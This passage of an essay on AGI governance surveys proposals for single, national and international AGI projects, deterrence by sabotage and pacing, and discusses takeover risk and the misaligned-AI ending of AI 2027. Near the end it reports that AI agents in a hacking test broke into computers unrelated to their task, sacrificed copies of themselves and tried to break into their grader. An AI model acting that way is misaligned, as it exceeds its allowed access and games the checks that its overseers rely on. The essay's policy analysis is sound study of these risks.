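Bostrom worked on similar problems in the decade after *Superintelligence*. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he considered whether developers should share their work. He thought openness could make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI's benefits but could also make a race more dangerous. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) listed priorities for policy on superintelligence, including safety, benefits for everyone, and continuity with existing arrangements.

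Bostrom later proposed a model that he called "basically the status quo" in a preamble for LessWrong. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that one or more companies should develop AGI while investors around the world, including foreign governments, buy shares in them. Bostrom did not claim great confidence in the model, and published it so that people could compare it with other plans.

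Several parties would share control. The company would choose its products. The host government, probably the United States, could block a dangerous product or halt development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Shareholders would vote, and other governments could regulate the company's products within their own borders. Bostrom also suggests putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys. The data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signals, so two-thirds of them could shut the data centres down if the United States seized the company.

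Bostrom prefers property law to a new organisation because courts, companies and investors already know how to use it. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, and rival countries could profit from the leading project without winning the race. He also argues that the model is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares their inequality using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 worldwide, compared with perhaps 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership.

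That comparison works better for profits than for power. One version of Bostrom's plan has shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and reserves some of the 1,000-vote shares for founders. If the founders owned 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but his plan leaves this to whoever sets up the company.

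Bostrom acknowledges the model's drawbacks. A project under an ideal version of the United Nations would include more people, and a collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation. People in poor countries would have very little influence as shareholders. The host country would collect most of the company's taxes and might stop it from selling its best AI abroad. China would probably still build its own AI. He argues that perfect plans are unlikely to be adopted, so the model should be compared with a secret national project or a closely held company.

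The proposal also leaves room for a singleton. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. With one company, governments could restrict its rivals' access to chips, refuse them licences and let the company buy them. If that company gained a decisive strategic advantage, its obedience to the law would depend on whether the host state could still compel it. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that by then people will have better advice about what should replace it.

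### Whether institutions can keep up

Critics of all these plans say that institutions move too slowly, and Bostrom largely agrees in the case of a fast takeoff. He compares it to a military campaign, which no government can run by issuing regulations. Someone has to decide quickly, and the outcome depends heavily on who that is. He suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government representatives inside the firm, or a permanent oversight board. These would speed up supervision but leave it to fewer people, who would have less time to consult others.

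Events in 2026 give the critics a good deal of support. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and its power to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover took effect in August 2026. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, the first group from August 2026 to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. An AI whose capability doubled every four months would become 16 times as capable during the first group's 16-month delay.

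American states have acted while Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report that month. The accord goes further on auditing than California's law does, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

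These examples show that governments have not yet treated AI as an emergency, and anyone whose plan relies on them has to explain what would change their minds. The examples do not show that institutions can't act quickly, because the EU chose to postpone its rules and the companies that signed the accord could have supported a binding law.

Governments could save time by deciding in advance what would trigger action. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose would work the same way, and Buterin's weekly signatures would let governments stop large AI systems by declining to sign. But someone would have to choose the threshold before anyone had seen the danger it was meant to detect. A low threshold would cause expensive false alarms, and each one would increase pressure to raise it.

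## One AGI project or several?

The institutions in the previous section would regulate several AI companies and leave them separate. Since 2024 other writers have asked whether Western governments should merge the companies' most advanced work into a single project. Their question revived the argument about singletons in a narrower form. A merged Western project would not be a singleton while China had a comparable project. But if the Western project gained a decisive strategic advantage, whoever ran it could turn it into a singleton.

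### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released the book-length *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Chapter IV, "The Project", compares the change he expected to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks. He expected officials to become frightened in about 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI hacked a critical system or after they found Chinese spies in the leading companies. The companies would then "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers might not become government employees, since the companies could work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

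Aschenbrenner's main argument was that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that a chief executive should no more control it than control the nuclear arsenal. He also thought that only intelligence agencies could keep Chinese spies out, and that competing startups would not slow down for safety. He imagined someone having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as reports arrived that China had stolen the latest model. He doubted that regulation could handle such decisions.

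Aschenbrenner pointed out that America's constitution, courts and customs have long restrained its army, and that its generals can refuse illegal orders. The weak point in his argument about command is that a project that replaced soldiers and officials with obedient machines would remove the restraint of human refusal, which is how the AI-enabled coups described earlier could succeed. He wanted the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, but confirmation would do little to restrain them afterwards.

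Aschenbrenner presented a government AGI project mainly as a forecast, though he also called it the only sane choice. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such forecasts help to create the dangerous world they describe, because they encourage governments to treat AI as a matter of national defence. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast itself, arguing that armies depend on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, yet governments mostly buy these from private firms because nationalising them would be expensive and unnecessary. The comparison is fair for AI that spreads slowly through the economy, but weaker for AI that could give its owner a decisive military lead within months. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's expectation that AGI was close.

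### A congressional commission takes up the idea

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar five months later. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The Commission recommended multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority label, which obliges suppliers to fill the programme's orders before others. Despite the programme's name, the recommendation does not mention merging companies. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to superintelligence, so the goal was more ambitious than the word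 "AGI" suggests.

In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His answer leaves open whether anyone could control AGI. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist complained that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

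### Would one project slow the race?

Two weeks after the Commission reported, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compared one project with several in more detail than Aschenbrenner or the Commission had. They defined centralising as merging all Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. They treated the West as roughly the United States, because Google DeepMind's data centres are mostly there and they assumed that AGI would arrive too soon for other Western countries to catch up.

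A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety than the teams in the race model described earlier. But Davidson and Hadshar expected only a modest improvement. Teams inside the project might still compete, and governments could regulate separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

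The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power might enlarge the American lead, which would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China could respond by merging its own projects. Suppose American companies are 24 months from AGI and China is 30. Pooling computers cuts the American time to 18 months, but the merger alarms China into cutting its own to 22. The lead falls from six months to four, and both sides have less time to prepare.

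Bureaucracy might also slow a merged project, and China might try to obstruct it by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

Several readers thought slowing down would be an advantage because it would give researchers more time to solve alignment. One blamed centralised funding for decades of poor progress in nuclear fusion, and another replied that fusion had needed better magnets and materials. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the effect of a merger because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it began, whereas AI already has several well-funded competitors that a merger would disrupt.

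### Guarding the model

A trained model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, merging the companies into one project could bring the spies into its secure site along with the researchers.

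Davidson and Hadshar thought a single AGI project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help. But it would also be a more attractive target, and attacks might start earlier. It could be too big to guard easily, for example if the government replaced three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000.

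One reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing from one central project and a 33% chance of stealing from each of three smaller ones, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To keep the combined risk at 50%, each smaller project would have to reduce the thief's chance to about 21%. These figures assume that the three attempts are independent. If the government supplied the same defences to all three projects, the attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk would be closer to 33%.

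Hadshar expected the government to be able to give two to five projects very strong security. Another reader objected that the report compared projects on the same date, when a merged project might have a better model to steal. The reader argued that, at equal capability, thieves would have the same incentive either way and the central project would have better defences. Davidson and Hadshar replied that a national merger would itself convince China that AGI was worth stealing. They concluded that a single project would probably keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states, but might not keep them from China.

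### Who would check a single project?

Davidson and Hadshar oppose a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any separate company, and no rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Competing companies have to sell good products or lose customers, but a monopoly could keep its strongest AI for itself and charge high prices for weaker versions. A single project would probably also be closer to the White House than each of several would be, because there is only one president.

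The government could require the project to share its technology, publish what its systems can do and stay out of politics. But the government could later drop these requirements, whereas competing companies have to sell access to survive. Davidson and Hadshar asked what would stop the project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power, and they had seen no plan that was nearly robust enough.

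Their most interesting compromise would centralise only pre-training, the most expensive stage of training, and the safety tests. More than five companies would then adapt the resulting models and sell them. This would end the Western race to train bigger models without giving one seller a monopoly. But the central project would have every model first, and it could also build AI research agents for its own use. If those agents sped up its research enough, the companies would depend on it too much to do much to check its power.

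Davidson and Hadshar thought centralising was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they were very unsure. They thought it mattered more to get a good version of either arrangement than to choose between them. They also put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do.

Whether a merger would reduce the overall risk could depend on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Merging would then lower the takeover risk by two points if it starts at 10%, too little to offset the added risk of dictatorship, but by ten points if it starts at 50%. Davidson and Hadshar answered that even people who expect a takeover should hesitate to support a merger, because it might speed up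 the race with China and so make a takeover more likely.

They also denied that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can both make money. To stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, governments could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. Governments would have to enforce this while they could still compel the leader to comply.

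### One bad project or one good one

The strongest objection in the comments came from a reader who applied Bostrom's urn to AGI projects. As with Yudkowsky's deck of cards, each additional project is another chance to draw a catastrophe. The reader thought that attack is much easier than defence, so a good AI that arrived a few months earlier would not help much. He wanted one carefully controlled project that would use its first aligned AIs for alignment research before building anything stronger.

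Davidson replied that one good project might instead save the others. It could find a way to align AI and share it, or provide convincing evidence that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power. If each project independently has a 40% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one of five projects finds it is 92%. More projects therefore make it more likely both that one succeeds and that one causes a disaster, and the question is whether a single success or failure would affect everyone else.

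The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors or that customers would insist on alignment. In 2025 he added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including him, had switched to those models because they were more capable. The reply accepted part of this but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. It said two projects were still probably better than one, and now probably better than six as well.

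The reader and Davidson also used "centralised" differently. The reader thought that rules strict enough to determine who may train which models amount to central control, while Davidson reserved the word for one project with sole control of the technology. The distinction is important because a regulator with a veto, though very powerful, could stop a dangerous training run without owning a superintelligence.

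Other readers asked who would run the project. One expected President Trump to appoint somebody who did not care about the dangers. Another thought a single project would be easier to pause, because fewer people would have to agree. Both could be right, because a decision made by fewer people depends more on who those people are.

### Secrecy and the committee in *AI 2027*

In an April 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, argued against developing AGI in secret, which is probably how a project on a secure site would work. He had previously thought that openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He warned that if a company or government hid its most capable systems, perhaps a few dozen people would have to judge whether the systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide what to do with them. Outside scientists could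 not find mistakes, and the public could not object to decisions it didn't know about.

This conflicts only partly with Aschenbrenner's case for tight security, because a project could secure its weights while publishing what its systems can do and what rules it trains them to follow. Kokotajlo had recommended such disclosures, along with protection for whistleblowers. But a report that a project had reached a new level of capability might alarm rivals into racing, so his earlier worry still partly applies.

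The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published the same month, shows how a merger might happen under pressure. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research, and China steals one of its models. In late 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be misaligned. Government officials join the company's executives on an oversight committee, without the government taking over the company, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using the system.

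The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee continues, and AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and brings in outside researchers. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives him emergency powers over industry, to transfer most of the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, and its researchers succeed in aligning its AI. Some committee members begin to imagine taking over the world, while others try to make the committee as a whole responsible for the AI so that no individual can take over. The world ends up with a federal government that is nominally under the United Nations but obviously controlled by the United States.

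Even the good ending is therefore close to a singleton. It depends on a few people voting well and then restraining one another, and the committee gets outside help only because of a whistleblower. *AI 2027* does not recommend this ending as a plan. A story cannot show that events would go this way, but this one illustrates Kokotajlo's objection.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) proposes an AGI project that several governments would control. Its central idea is that the United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would need real influence over only a few major decisions. The researchers thought this would be more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic than full joint control.

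Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, a jointly owned international satellite business, is a closer precedent for an AGI project than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. The paper's reason is that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) proposed nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. The proposal leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, because including it would make China less likely to join later.

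Members would invest in the project and agree not to train frontier models outside it. Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the rules | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as what rules the AI must follow and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one.

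Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and the two-thirds rule counted only votes that someone could cast, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass major decisions by itself unless the second requirement, the founders' consent, also applied. Yet the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions only the two-thirds rule. A treaty that followed it could remove the main limit on American power.

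MacAskill also proposed physical protections. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have switches to disable the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among the founders, so that any six founders, but no fewer, could unlock them. He admitted that the United States might refuse the switches. Even if it accepted them, the switches at American sites would work only until an American government found a way to disable them.

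Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its AI, a share of its profits and a promise that it would not violate their sovereignty, provided they didn't train frontier models or attack members. The United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Its allies could also pressure it to join by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill thought such threats were far-fetched at the time but would be more plausible if leaders believed that whoever built AGI first could disempower everyone else.

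He tentatively preferred this plan to an American national project, regulated companies or a project under the UN. He has since become more hesitant, because he now expects AI's improvement of its own software to have a smaller effect and thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

### Would a coalition resist tyranny better?

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project became a de facto world government by the route MacAskill had described in 2025. Such a project might disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival system. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could seize it first. A national project would not face that danger, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chips unless they got access. A coalition would divide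 power best inside the project, and it would also be the hardest for outsiders to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer enemies and could include the whole chip supply chain.

To show why a coalition might still be safer, MacAskill and Hadshar supposed a 20% chance that the leader of any given democratic country would try to make the project autocratic. If such a plot needed all four countries in a coalition, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The earlier calculation with five powers was less favourable because a majority was enough to ruin the world. The four-country example is also too favourable for MacAskill's own design, in which the United States would control ordinary decisions and hold half the computers. Much of the protection would therefore depend on whether the other founders could stop a single bad American president.

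One commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, added that the member countries could be much less independent than the calculation assumes. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so similar parties could win power in several member countries at once. He wanted a system that could survive many simultaneous failures.

MacAskill and Hadshar preferred a coalition of democracies to a project that includes every country. They cited a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. They also argued that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while including all eight billion people multiplies it by only about another 80. This comparison makes sense as a measure of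 moral variety, because a fairly small group can contain most of the important disagreements, but it is a much weaker measure of legitimacy, because the coalition would leave billions of people under a government they have no say in.

They wanted each country's share of the votes to stay fixed, because AGI might let countries create digital citizens in large numbers. A country of 10 million people that doubled its population every year would have more than 10 billion after ten years, and could win any worldwide election. Fixed shares would prevent this, but would become less and less fair as populations changed. This is one reason the founding agreement would be temporary. The draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. The founders would still have to negotiate those arrangements when the project might no longer need anyone's consent.

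### What governments have done

The US government has invoked the Manhattan Project but has not combined the leading AI companies into a single project. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, keeping all four as competing suppliers. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI-assisted research. Leading AI companies agreed to help but continued to build their own models.

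The White House accord of September 2026, described in the previous section, also deals with each company separately. These steps fit the view that governments prefer to be customers of a military technology rather than its owners. They are weaker evidence about what a president would do after the kind of shock that Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* describe.

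## Entente, deterrence and pacing

Whether the West builds AGI in one project or several, its governments have to decide how to deal with China. Writers on strategy have proposed that democracies win the race and then offer everyone else terms, that rival powers threaten to sabotage one another's projects, or that those in the lead slow down. These proposals would distribute power differently, so the choice among them affects whether a singleton forms.

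### Winning first and sharing afterwards

In October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, taking the name from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. He expected powerful AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy. It would also improve propaganda and surveillance, which help dictators. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

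The strategy has four parts:

- A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead, perhaps only a temporary one. It secures its supply chain, scales up its AI quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
- The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, which is the stick.
- It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.
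- The remaining adversaries become so isolated that they do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He also expected AI to weaken dictators from below. Democracies could offer information services that autocracies couldn't block, and dissidents could have an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

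He compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. That comparison also shows the risk of sharing. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The coalition would have more control if it ran the AI in its own data centres and sold only access, since it could cut off a customer at any time. But its customers would then depend on its goodwill.

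### Would the entente be a singleton?

An entente would not be a singleton at first, because several governments would share the lead and rivals with nuclear weapons could still threaten them. Even the United States in 1991 was a hegemon rather than a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since it had no equal but thousands of Soviet warheads remained.

The end state is harder to classify. If the last adversaries gave up competing and the coalition made its advantage durable, nobody outside it could threaten its supremacy. It could probably also dictate other countries' borders and taxes, even if it never did. Whether it was a singleton would then depend on whether its members acted as one agency. They would come close if they put their AI under a joint command, but if each member kept its own systems, they would be several powers with an agreement that an election in one of them could end.

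The entente is therefore best understood as a coalition that could become a singleton without anyone deciding that it should. That singleton would be fairly open, since its voters could change its policies, but people in the countries that had accepted its bargain would have no vote.

### Tegmark's reply

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides in a "suicide race" lose if either reaches the goal. He put AGI in the second category because he thought companies were much closer to building it than to controlling it. In his view, a Western push for AGI would almost guarantee a Chinese one, and both sides would then neglect safety.

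His evidence was the state of alignment research in 2024, most of which trained language models not to say harmful things. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with other software, and research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He thought a company that claimed to have a secret one must be lying, because it would want a rival that won the race to be able to control its AGI. This argument overlooks a possible commercial reason for secrecy, since a method that makes AI reliable also makes it more useful.

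Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", controllable AI that helps with specific goals such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for its own protection, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Like an unapproved drug, AGI would not be allowed until its makers could quantify its danger. He noted that jet engines must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and that regulators set a similar annual limit for nuclear reactor meltdowns. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they would have a reason to push other countries to adopt them. The two states would then police one dangerous technology for the whole world, much as they would under MIRI's proposed halt.

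A commenter on the post thought the main disagreement was over whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger, and guessed that Amodei puts the first at 5–25% and the second at 50–75% if nobody intervenes. Suppose the two outcomes are equally bad, and that the entente would cut the chance of permanent dictatorship from 50% to 10% as long as people kept control of AI. If racing under the entente carries a 25% risk of losing control, the total risk is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 33%, which is better than the 50% risk without the entente. If racing carries a 60% risk, the total is 64%, which is worse. The break-even point is about 44%. This comparison favours Tegmark because it assumes that nobody would lose control of AI without the entente.

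### Deterrence by sabotage

The entente also requires its adversaries to stand by while the coalition builds a force they cannot resist. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, doubted that adversaries would do so. They argued that a state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

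States would therefore prefer to wreck the project. They could covertly degrade its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought the major powers were already close to it, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

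They also described AI advances that a state might fear enough to act against. AI might find nuclear submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or make a working missile shield, and any of these could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. As a precedent for preventive attack, they noted that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the precedent also shows that governments may decide against such attacks.

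MAIM is modeled on Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable when each side's missiles could survive an attack, but MAIM works only while each side's AI projects are vulnerable to one. This conflicts with the plans in the previous section to protect a Western project from Chinese spies, because the same security may also keep out saboteurs.

### What the threat depends on

States have to detect a dangerous project before they can stop it. The biggest data centres are easy to find, but satellites can't show what their computers are doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore calls for transparency into data centres. Even full transparency at the biggest sites would miss a smaller project that used better methods.

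The threat also has to be credible. Suppose sabotage would stop a rival's project 80% of the time but carry a 20% chance of war, and suppose the war would be 80% as bad as domination by the rival or its runaway AI. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the project would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of leading to such domination. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible would not take the risk, and a rival that knew this would not be deterred. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested putting data centres far from cities. Fewer people would die in an attack, which should make the threat more credible.

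Finally, each side needs to know what would provoke an attack. The three men proposed "escalation ladders", which set out in advance how a state would respond to each step its rival took. They admitted that thresholds are hard to define. AI development is gradual, and AI already writes much of the code for its successors, so no single step clearly begins a bid for dominance. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Its rival might also misjudge a step and attack an ordinary commercial project.

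*Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as racing, because mutual threats would slow both sides down, but it objects that the arrangement could become dangerously unstable. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could threaten them only with missiles, and every dispute over AI would then risk open war.

A defender of MAIM could reply that rivals might agree to limit their protection. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, restricted American and Soviet defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But AI companies also need good security against criminals and terrorists, which *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends. It would be hard to write a rule that allowed this security but forbade protection against a rival state.

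### Amodei's second thoughts

Early in 2026 Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gave his own reasons to distrust deterrence. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as a human. Such a country might track down nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also win through propaganda and surveillance, leaving no clear moment to retaliate.

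His fear was much the same as the one behind MAIM, but he drew the opposite conclusion. MAIM predicts that threatened states will attack early, while he thought democracies had to stay ahead. He worried that the leader could gain a runaway advantage by using AI to build better AI. He was also dissatisfied with a stalemate, because several equal powers could each use AI to repress their own people, much as the three superstates repress theirs in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

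The magazine Current Affairs called this a shockingly simplistic division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It pointed out that the arrangement would give AI to an American military that had recently invaded another country. Amodei had anticipated part of this criticism. He ranked democracies second among the actors he feared, after the Chinese Communist Party, and included AI companies on the same list. He proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. He also wanted great caution over fully autonomous weapons, to prevent a handful of people from commanding an army of drones on their own.

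These limits would depend on domestic courts and legislatures, because a coalition stronger than everyone else would face no serious outside pressure. He also raised the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists, as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. If the strongest alliance enforced that view, it would impose the same form of government on every country, which is closer to a singleton than anything in his 2024 essay.

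At this point he still considered it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. If one company stopped, others would build it nearly as quickly, and dictatorships would continue whatever the democracies agreed. The one way he saw to gain a little time was for democracies to deny China chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to work more carefully.

### From a buffer to a slowdown

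By September 2026 Amodei had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

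According to the New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, investigators from the testing organisation METR reported that the agents in the attack broke into computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

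A leading company's failure to keep control of agents far short of superintelligence is some of the best evidence so far for Tegmark's view. The evidence is limited because the agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI wanted to measure their ability to break into computers.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow, during training as well as before release.
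2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need an exemption from antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to improve alignment, testing and researchers' understanding of what happens inside models. He did not ask companies to stop training them.

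### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wanted to slow American progress and also to widen the American lead over China with chip controls and better protection against theft. These aims are compatible because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, though The New Indian Express describes an unresolved tension between them. Unless China slows down too, a nine-month lead lets the leading companies delay by at most nine months before China overtakes them, and a delay of a year or two requires a lead that long. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model four months after its release, but Amodei estimates that China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and the effect of that shortage may grow.

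However, each measure that widens the lead gives China less reason to cooperate. The column illustrates the problem with a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In it, two rivals choose whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. There are four possible situations:

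- In Safe Harmony, both sides pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

The columnist thinks Amodei's plan assumes Subversion. According to the column, the way out of Subversion in the model is for the laggard to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

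A simpler calculation is more favorable to export controls. Suppose China expects a sprint to give it a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100 points and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Sprinting is worthwhile unless China thinks it would lose more than 150 points in the disaster. If export controls cut its chance of winning to 10%, that threshold falls to 50 points. Both methods therefore help. The threshold also rises in proportion to the prize, so leaders do harm when they say that the winner takes everything. Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China led, nothing else would matter.

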